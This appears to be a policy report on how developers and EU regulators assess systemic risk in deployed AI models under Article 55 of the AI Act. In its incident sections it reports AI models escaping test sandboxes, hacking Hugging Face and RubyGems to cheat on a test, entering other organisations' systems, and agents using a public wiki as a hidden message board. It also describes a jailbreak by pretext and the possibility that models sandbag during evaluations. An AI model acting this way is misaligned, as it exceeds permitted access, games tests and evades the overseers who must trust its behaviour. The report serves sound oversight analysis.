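This criticism understates what signatories must report to the AI Office. They have to justify their criteria for acceptable risk and explain in the Model Report how they decided to go ahead. But the criticism is right that the public may see only a summary, and that the Code has no clear rule for when to stop testing.

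In the Code's defence, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. Leaving the choice of tests open is also practical, because models improve so quickly that a benchmark written into the Code in 2025 might have been too easy a year later, and companies could have trained their models to pass it.

That justifies leaving the choice of tests open, but it is a poor reason for having no common reporting format. Providers could keep their own methods and still report, in the same units, how much help the model gave, to whom, and compared with what. The AI Office would still be relying on the companies' own figures, so the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes calls for the EU to be able to verify evaluation results as well as compute. GovAI notes that some of its recommendations need new guidance from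 the AI Office or a revised Code, so providers can't solve the whole problem alone.

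## How can developers and evaluators assess a model that is already deployed?

When the first Article 55 assessments of older models fall due in August 2027, some of those models will have been on the market for more than two years. Unlike the developer of a new model, their developers will have a record of how people have used them. They have to assess the model they offer from August 2027 onwards, including any older version that customers can still select. Article 55 does not require them to reconstruct the assessment they would have written on the release date.

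Anthropic has already tried something similar. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the models that the company had in use in summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4, which came out before the Act's cut-off date. It found a very low but not negligible risk that the models would take harmful actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues reviewed the report inside the company, and METR reviewed it from outside, using internal documents, written answers and interviews (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The exercise covered only part of one of the Code's four risks and was unrelated to the AI Act, but it shows that a developer can do this work after release.

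### What can old records show?

Most developers will still have some usage logs, abuse reports and pre-release test results. Logs are good evidence that something happened but much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the assessor may have searched the wrong logs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have run without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of tests with internet access that Anthropic had overlooked and noticed only while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found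 nothing else as serious. The second search is far better evidence than the first, although it relies on Claude to judge its own behaviour.

A developer that cannot review every conversation can read a random sample. If it reads n conversations and finds no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000, that is 0.1%, or up to 40,000 conversations a month on a service that handles 40 million. A targeted search, for example for the names of toxins, will find more cases, but the developer can't estimate the overall rate from it.

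Assessors also need to check records of safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models up to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. An assessor should therefore look for logs showing that a filter was running, since a policy document shows only that the developer meant it to run.

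Long use without visible harm is also some evidence that a model is safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cites weeks of public use without major incidents as a reason for more confidence in Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument that this model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have rejected the argument on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests since the release supported it and nobody had reported the model automating any key field of research.

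That reasoning works for events that would be hard to hide, but it is much weaker for misuse that could go unnoticed, such as a few people asking the model for help with a toxin.

Old test results are useful only if the developer knows which version of the model it tested and which instructions and tools the model had. A score from 2025 sets only a lower limit on what the model could do, because the testers may not have brought out its full abilities. If only the scores survive, the developer has to repeat the tests to follow the Code, because the Model Report must include sample inputs and outputs.

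### Which version did the testers test?

New tests are the best evidence of a model's current abilities, but each result applies only to the version and set-up tested. A developer can identify the version by its *hash*, a short code computed from the parameter file that will be different if any parameter is changed. The developer should also record the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the filters, the tools and the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are.

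Evaluators should also record the scoring method. In multiple-choice tests, they can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer, or let it write a reply and grade that. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can score differently under the two methods. The paper's framework is designed for both new systems and those already in use, but it has not yet been validated in practice.

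Outside evaluators usually access the model through an API and have to trust its version label. The developer may change the parameters, the system prompt or a filter without telling them. Evaluators can detect some of these changes by repeating a fixed set of questions. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly in January, a result below about 75% in June is hard to explain by chance, though evaluators can't tell from the score what changed.

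### Why can an old model do more than it used to?

People may find better ways to use a model even if its parameters stay the same. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If a program runs the model 20 times independently and checks each attempt automatically, at least one attempt will succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Better instructions, longer working time and access to specialist software can also raise its success rate.

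A developer that has kept its old test set-up can separate these gains from the effects of its own updates. In this invented example, it gives two versions the same 40 hacking tasks:

| | Test set-up of March 2025 | Test set-up of March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of March 2025 | 6 solved | 13 solved |
| Current version | 8 solved | 17 solved |

The newer tools add seven to nine tasks and the updates add two to four. With the newer tools, the unchanged March 2025 version solves more than twice as many tasks as it did in the developer's old records. The most important figure for the risk assessment is 17, the number of tasks the current version solves with current tools, because criminals will use that combination. That result is imprecise because the test has only 40 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 58%.

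The model's true ability may be even higher if it notices that it is being tested and holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### What if the test questions have leaked?

Many public benchmarks are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on their questions and answers. Memorising the answers to a biology exam makes a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is, but learning to refuse the exact requests in a safety benchmark makes it look safer than it is, which is the worse error in an Article 55 assessment.

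Evaluators can check whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing scores. If the model gets 85% on the public questions and 68% on the new ones, memorisation is the likely reason. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark if its contamination score reached 0.40, and mark the ability it was meant to measure as "N/A" instead of zero.

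An older model is easier to test on questions it has not seen. If it stopped training in 2025, for example, questions written in 2027 cannot have been in its training data. The developer still has to count later updates as training and block web searches during the test. Outside evaluators who use private questions have another problem, because sending the questions through an API gives the developer a copy, which it could use to train its next version.

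### The EuroSafeAI index

Outsiders have made one public attempt to test models for the Code's four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks and ran them on 18 models. Most of the items test how a model responds to harmful requests.

Each item goes through three stages. First, the model gets the original question, which may have leaked, so the result is used only for comparison. Second, it gets the question in four altered forms: reworded, in a more formal or casual tone, reframed (for example as a request for a list of steps), and with a follow-up that asks it to reconsider. Third, another AI model builds a realistic setting around the question, giving the tested model a job, background documents and some pressure to complete the task.

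In one example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a direct request to create an AI for propaganda against feminist movements, but complied when someone posing as a government consultant made the same request and attached meeting notes.

The index reports an average over the second and third stages, and a worst-case score that takes only the lowest result for each item. These are the results for five of the models, on a scale where 100 is safest:

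| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Realistic settings | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 87 | 93 | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 69 | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 48 | 51 | 38 | 45 | 16 |

Altering the questions moved no model's average score by more than 3.5 points, so there is little sign that the models had merely memorised the original wording. The realistic settings mattered much more. Compared with the original questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 21 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained eight. An assessor who tested DeepSeek's model only with plain questions would have overestimated its safety.

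Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average. Some of that gap would appear even if the wording made no difference. A model that randomly gives a safe answer 90% of the time averages 90, but it gives five safe answers in a row only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 59. The worst case is still worth reporting because people who want a harmful answer can keep trying.

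There are other reasons to treat the scores with care. A human checker compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. Of the 16 manipulation items with new wording or tone, only 8 did. Where a benchmark had no fixed answer key, models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded the replies, and these companies' models also scored highest. This could reflect bias in the grading, although the graders agreed with human raters almost as well as the humans agreed with each other on a sample of fewer than 100 replies.

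The bigger limitation for an Article 55 assessment is that the index mostly measures whether a model is willing to help with something harmful. The Code's risk tiers mainly concern what it is able to do. A weak model that cheerfully explains how to make a bomb, and gets it wrong, scores badly without being very dangerous. Emmerson and colleagues partly address this with a slider that brings in the model's general capability:

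score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight the user gives to capability. Suppose a strong model has s = 80 and c = 60, and a weak one has s = 50 and c = 10. If w is zero, the strong model looks safer, 80 to 50. If w is 0.5, the weak model looks safer, 67 to 57. The ranking therefore depends on the user's choice of w, which no test can settle. General capability is also a poor guide to specific skills such as virology.

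Emmerson and colleagues do not offer the index as proof of legal compliance. In their survey of 21 users, only ten said they understood what the scores do not represent. The developer of an older model can use the index as an inexpensive first check, and its code is public. The index includes Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, so it can be used for older models.

### Do public benchmarks cover the Code's risks?

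*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) matched existing benchmark questions to the Code and, according to Emmerson and colleagues, found substantial gaps in coverage.

The index also covers risks unevenly. The two AI graders both scored about 12,000 replies, of which 55% concerned manipulation and fewer than 5% loss of control. These figures exclude multiple-choice items, so they show the balance only roughly. Loss of control may be the hardest risk to cover. Evaluators can easily ask a model for an insulting message and grade the answer, but to test whether it would evade its operators, they have to give it a believable chance to do so.

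Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them, and adding more questions may not solve this problem.

A developer therefore can't rely on public benchmark scores alone in its assessment file. For each scenario, it should list what the public tests measure, write its own tests for the rest, and label anything it still cannot measure as unmeasured, because readers could mistake a blank for a clean result.

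### What can an assessor conclude when records are gone?

Some evidence will no longer exist. Developers may have deleted *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), versions they have retired, and records of where the training data came from.

Tests can often make up for missing training records. A developer that no longer knows whether it trained a model on papers about dangerous viruses can test whether the model can answer questions about their contents. Correct answers show that the model contains the information. If the answers are wrong, the model might still contain it, and the developer can check by training a copy on a small amount of related material and testing that copy. This second test requires access to the model's parameters.

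If a model behaves deceptively in tests, earlier checkpoints could show at which stage of training the behaviour began. A developer who has lost those checkpoints can still measure the behaviour and try to correct it, but can only guess where it came from.

If the developer has deleted a retired model version, nobody can reproduce an incident that involved it. The developer can run the logged inputs on the current version, but a harmless answer could mean either that an update fixed the problem or that the original harmful answer occurred by chance. The developer should run the inputs many times and avoid claiming that the fault is gone on the basis of one harmless answer.

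### How much can outside evaluators see?

An evaluator who uses an API tests the model and its filters together. If the system refuses to explain a step in making a weapon, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is unable to explain it or a filter blocked the answer. Some developers also hide the model's reasoning or suspend accounts that send dangerous requests. API tests can prove that users can get harmful help, but not that the model is incapable of giving it.

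Evaluators can also review the developer's own evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions was low. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that serious misalignment would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage.

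METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but Jurkovic and colleagues based that judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

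Developers of older models can argue that a model's limited capabilities limit its risk. This argument gets stronger as the model falls behind, at least compared with newer models. Developers can check it with tests today, although new tools can still undermine it.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, although it made no redactions. Anthropic has since widened METR's access. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal systems as its own risk team.

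Wider access gave METR more evidence than it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it.

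METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside review can therefore support a company's conclusion and still find that the company may have missed a warning sign.

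Both assessments give a date for the models they cover. Models change often, and without a date readers can't tell whether an assessment covers the version they are using. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the period from 16 February to 16 March.

### Example: an assessment file for a model from March 2025

A hypothetical developer released a language model in March 2025 and still offers it through an API. The model has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, using about 3×10^25 FLOP. The developer updated it in September 2025 and May 2026, and customers can still choose any of the three versions. The company has signed the Code and starts its file in January 2027.

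The outline below shows how the file might look on 2 August 2027. In the last column, "Act" means the Act requires the developer to cover the subject, "Code" means signatories to the Code have promised to cover it, and "practice" means covering it is only good practice.

| Entry | Source and date | Confidence | Gap stated in the file | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute: 3×10^25 FLOP | Calculation from parameters and tokens, January 2027 | High | Chip records for one month of training are missing, but a 30% error would not bring the figure below 10^25 | Act |
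| Three versions on offer | Hashes of the stored files, January 2027 | High for the two updates, medium for the first version | No hash from March 2025, so the developer cannot prove that the first file is unchanged | Code; hashes are practice |
| Training data | Contracts and crawler records, 2023 to 2024 | Medium | No list of websites for a fifth of the web text | Act |
| Tests before release | Summary of scores, February 2025 | Low | Questions, answers and tool settings are lost, so the risk estimate does not use these scores | Practice |
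| Usage | Random sample of 3,000 conversations from the logs, February 2027 | Medium | No logs before June 2025 or from customers whose contracts forbid storage; the sample could miss misuse rarer than 1 in 1,000 | Code |
| Past incidents | Abuse reports and staff emails, March 2025 to June 2027 | Medium | No central register before 2026; the developer found two incidents and may have missed others | Practice until August 2027, then Act |
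| Cyber offence: 17 of 40 tasks solved | New tests of the current version, March 2027 | Medium | The interval is 29% to 58%; no task took longer than a day | Act |
| CBRN: the model helps with some steps | Experts graded written answers, April 2027 | Low to medium | No laboratory study, so the effect on a real beginner is unknown | Act |
| Loss of control: no attempt to evade oversight | 200 simulated tasks, April 2027 | Low | No settled test method; the model may have recognised the tests | Act |
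| Manipulation: small effect on opinions | Experiment with 600 volunteers, May 2027 | Low | One conversation each, so nothing on months of contact or whole populations | Act |
| Safeguards: 4 of 300 attacks succeeded | Three weeks of adversarial testing, May 2027 | High for the attacks tried | No proof that the biology filter ran from August 2025 to February 2026 | Act |
| Outside evaluation | Tests with filters switched off, May 2027 | Medium | The evaluators had no access to the training data or to customers' conversations | Code |
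| Protection of the parameters | Simulated break-in, June 2027 | Medium | Access records before 2026 are incomplete, so an earlier theft might have gone unnoticed | Act |

Article 55 requires an assessment of systemic risks but does not name the four in the table, which come from the Code. Even so, a developer that has not signed the Code would have trouble explaining why it had left one of them out.

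Each gap needs a specific explanation, just as a gap in the public summary of training content does. For the biology filter, the file could record that the developer searched its backups and asked the two engineers in charge, but neither helped. The developer would then treat the filter as absent for those six months and search the stored conversations from that period for biological questions. The rating for August 2027 would be based on the tests from May.

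The confidence ratings should influence the decision. In the cyber tests, the current version solved 43% of the tasks, but the developer should plan for a figure near the top of the interval and for longer attacks than it tested. If its framework puts models that solve half the tasks in a higher tier, applying that tier's safeguards now would be sensible. The developer could also run more tasks to narrow the interval, which would shrink to about 35% to 50% with 160 tasks and the same success rate.

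The developer needs to decide separately what to do with the March 2025 version. It solved 13 tasks, so it is less capable than the current version, but it may be easier to trick into answering. The developer can repeat the adversarial tests on it or retire it before August. Retiring it is cheaper, but some customers will object, including any software firm whose high-risk product depends on it. The developer should keep a copy for its records.

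None of the 13 entries requires the developer to recover everything it has lost, and the Act does not require hashes, confidence ratings or a comparison with the 2025 tests. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several countries and found too little practical guidance on how to carry out the risk assessments those documents require.

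The optional entries are still worth including because the AI Office can ask for access to the model and test it itself. If its results differ from the developer's, the hashes and test settings will show whether both tested the same thing.

A public call for outside evaluators takes 20 business days, and most evaluations take about another 20. If the tests in March and April show that the model needs a new safeguard, the developer has to build it, repeat the affected tests and rewrite the report by the end of July. A developer that starts in May could meet that deadline only if its tests found no problems.

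## What can regulators demand, and what have they demanded so far?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. Article 88 of the Act gives it sole responsibility for supervising these models, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but there was no public sign that it had opened proceedings against a provider or fined one.

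### What can the Commission do about a model?

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | It has too little information to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Where necessary and appropriate |
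| 93 | Require the provider to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider | It broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Article 93 lets the Commission order providers to comply, but that power doesn't mention Article 55, which requires systemic-risk assessments. The Commission can fine a provider that skips this assessment, but it must evaluate the model before ordering specific safeguards. Before the Commission orders anything, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer its own safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

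The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply of a system, and recall also takes it away from customers who already have it. A developer that offers its model through an API can do both by switching the model off, but developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

A withdrawal would also affect companies that build on the model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises software teams to build their products so that they can switch models easily. If a firm has an exempt hiring tool, switching models would very probably end the exemption, which may be a bigger problem than the technical work.

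Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is €15 million, more than its annual turnover. If the same start-up sold a high-risk system, its maximum fine for breaching the requirements would be €300,000, because Article 99 uses the lower figure for small companies. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it could hardly impose the full €15 million on such a company.

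The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request under Article 91, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refusing access to its model. A provider can therefore face a fine for a false answer even if it complies with every rule on risk assessment.

### How does a case proceed?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations under Article 92 and fines under Article 101. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August.

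The Commission can ask for access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging where this is necessary to keep an evaluation confidential, which prevents the provider from keeping a copy of the test questions.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it looks at any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

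A case that may end in a fine has four main steps:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before this, so a demand for access doesn't have to wait for a formal case.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, apart from the authorities' internal documents.
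4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider breaks a binding commitment or the model's systemic risk changes significantly.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in details without creating new powers.

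The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the breach ends if it was continuing. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus the length of any court case.

### Which systems does the AI Office supervise?

High-risk systems are mainly the business of national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that also check ordinary products for safety. The original Act already gave the AI Office a role where the same company provides both a system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Digital Omnibus made the office exclusively responsible for most of these systems, and extended the rule to companies in the same group and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In practice, the division looks like this:

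| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool that a software firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
| Hiring tool from the model's developer or its subsidiary | AI Office |
| Medical device from the model's developer | National authority |
| Chatbot built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| System that an EU institution provides for its own use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

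The exceptions for systems that use their provider's own model also cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

An employer that buys the model developer's hiring tool still answers to its national authority, so one product can have two supervisors. If the national authority suspects the developer of a breach, it can ask the AI Office to look into the matter. The office then has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't.

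The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over models. Under the amended Act, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company cooperates. The Act's chapter on supervising models provides for neither inspections nor daily penalties. A company whose chatbot runs on its own model is subject to both sets of powers, although under recital 33 the office should not use one power to get round the limits on another.

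National supervision is less advanced. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The delay matters more for the prohibitions and transparency rules, which national authorities are already supposed to enforce, than for hiring tools, whose rules don't apply until December 2027.

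Under the Act, an authority can do little about an exempt hiring tool beyond enforcing the prohibitions, but it should be able to ask the firm to show that the exemption applies.

### What did the first information requests ask?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other dates in the press refer to when the news came out. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview published on 26 August, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026). The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies but didn't name them. The companies are in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak,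 2026).

The requests had two parts. In the interview, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that the questions on safety and security covered:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

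The other part, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

It is less clear who received the safety questions. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact. The AI Office may therefore also have had questions for companies that received no request. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request in August.

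The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not give a misleading answer, and the Omnibus takes the same approach to the AI Office's questions about AI systems. Article 91 doesn't make this distinction for models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request, which fits the wording of Article 101. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission's practice is to send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. The letters' title suggests that the Commission intends to work this way, but a provider that relied on this would be taking a risk.

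AFP calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A request does not mean the Commission has found, or even suspects, a breach. To establish a breach, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings, consider the provider's reply and adopt a decision that the provider can challenge in court.

### What has the Commission done about the incidents with AI agents?

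Days before the new powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed the first of the incidents in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems.

More cases became public in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. On 11 September, researchers described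 an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

The same day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for these providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The statement changed nothing legally, since Regnier announced no evaluation or order and Article 93 had already been in force for six weeks.

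In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The providers can argue that the models hacked Hugging Face and entered the other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests, not in a product that customers were using. But Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it, and the damage was outside the laboratory. The outcome may depend on whether each model involved was on the EU market, which the Commission has declined to discuss.

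The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the cases go ahead, they will be the first under the rules on general-purpose models.

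The AI Office has not announced an evaluation of its own under Article 92 either. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts for a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk. "Embedded" presumably means that evaluators work inside the company, which would fit the employee-level access in the procedural rules.

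### Who can report a problem?

The AI Office has opened three channels, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes:

- Anyone can complain about the provider of an AI system that the office supervises.
- People who work with a provider of systems or general-purpose models can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool.
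- Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider.

None of these is meant for members of the public who want to complain about a model. A publisher that can't find a developer's summary of training content can write to the AI Office, but the complaint tool covers only systems. A job applicant rejected by the software firm's hiring tool would have to go to a national authority.

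The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for risk assessments. An outsider can see that a summary is missing, but only someone with inside knowledge is likely to know that a company left a bad test result out of its Model Report.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Stan's July 2026 figure of 36 people covers only the AI Office unit that evaluates models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports slightly different numbers from a Commission official: 145 staff in total, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for the two teams. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with a technical background, according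 to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

These differences are small and could come from the date of each figure or from how the Commission counts vacancies and temporary staff. About 70 people work in the two units that do most of the enforcement, and roughly half of them assess the most advanced models.

The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU budget for 2027. The Omnibus gives the office more systems to supervise and requires that it have "adequate resources", but sets no number. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

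Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible because a proper evaluation of one model can take several specialists weeks, and the office must also read the Model Reports it receives and the replies of more than 30 companies. Touzet also expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

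The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice and says the office may use its formal powers if they are not enough. Talks are quicker than a formal case and suit a small staff, but outsiders cannot tell what the office asked for or whether the provider agreed. The Omnibus requires the office to publish its decisions on AI systems, but a dialogue that ends without a decision may leave no public record.

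### What can the AI Office do about an older model before August 2027?

In January 2027, the AI Office might suspect that the language model from March 2025, whose developer was preparing an assessment file, can help criminals attack hospital networks. The developer's Article 55 assessment isn't due until August, so the office can't treat its absence as a breach or fine the developer for it. The office can't use interim measures on that ground either, because they require preliminary evidence of an infringement.

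The office can ask questions informally, but it is less clear whether the developer has to answer a formal request. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and other information it needs to assess compliance. In January 2027, the developer may not have that documentation yet, and there is no compliance to assess. The Commission has a better basis for asking for the date the model first reached the EU market and what the developer has changed since, because it needs those facts to decide whether the later deadline applies.

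Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model on two grounds, one of which is to investigate systemic risks, whether or not the provider has broken a rule. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require safeguards under Article 93. It could also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, but it would have to explain why milder measures were not enough.

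The developer could object that Article 111(3) gives it until August 2027 to comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", and that giving the Commission access to the model is one of those obligations. This argument is plausible on the wording alone. The counterargument is that the extra time exists so that companies can prepare documents and assessments for models they built before the rules applied. Opening an API to evaluators takes little preparation, and a model released in March 2025 can be as dangerous as one released after the rules applied.

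The Commission probably has the better case on evaluations and safeguards. Its case would be weaker if it tried to fine the developer for refusing, because a court might hesitate to punish a company over a duty whose starting date is in doubt. No court has ruled on the question, and the Commission doesn't seem to have pressed it so far.

The same distinction applies to the copyright requests of August 2026. A company that had published no summary for a model from 2024 could reply that it had another year to publish one, but the summary for a model released in September 2025 was already overdue.

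## Do the rules apply retroactively?

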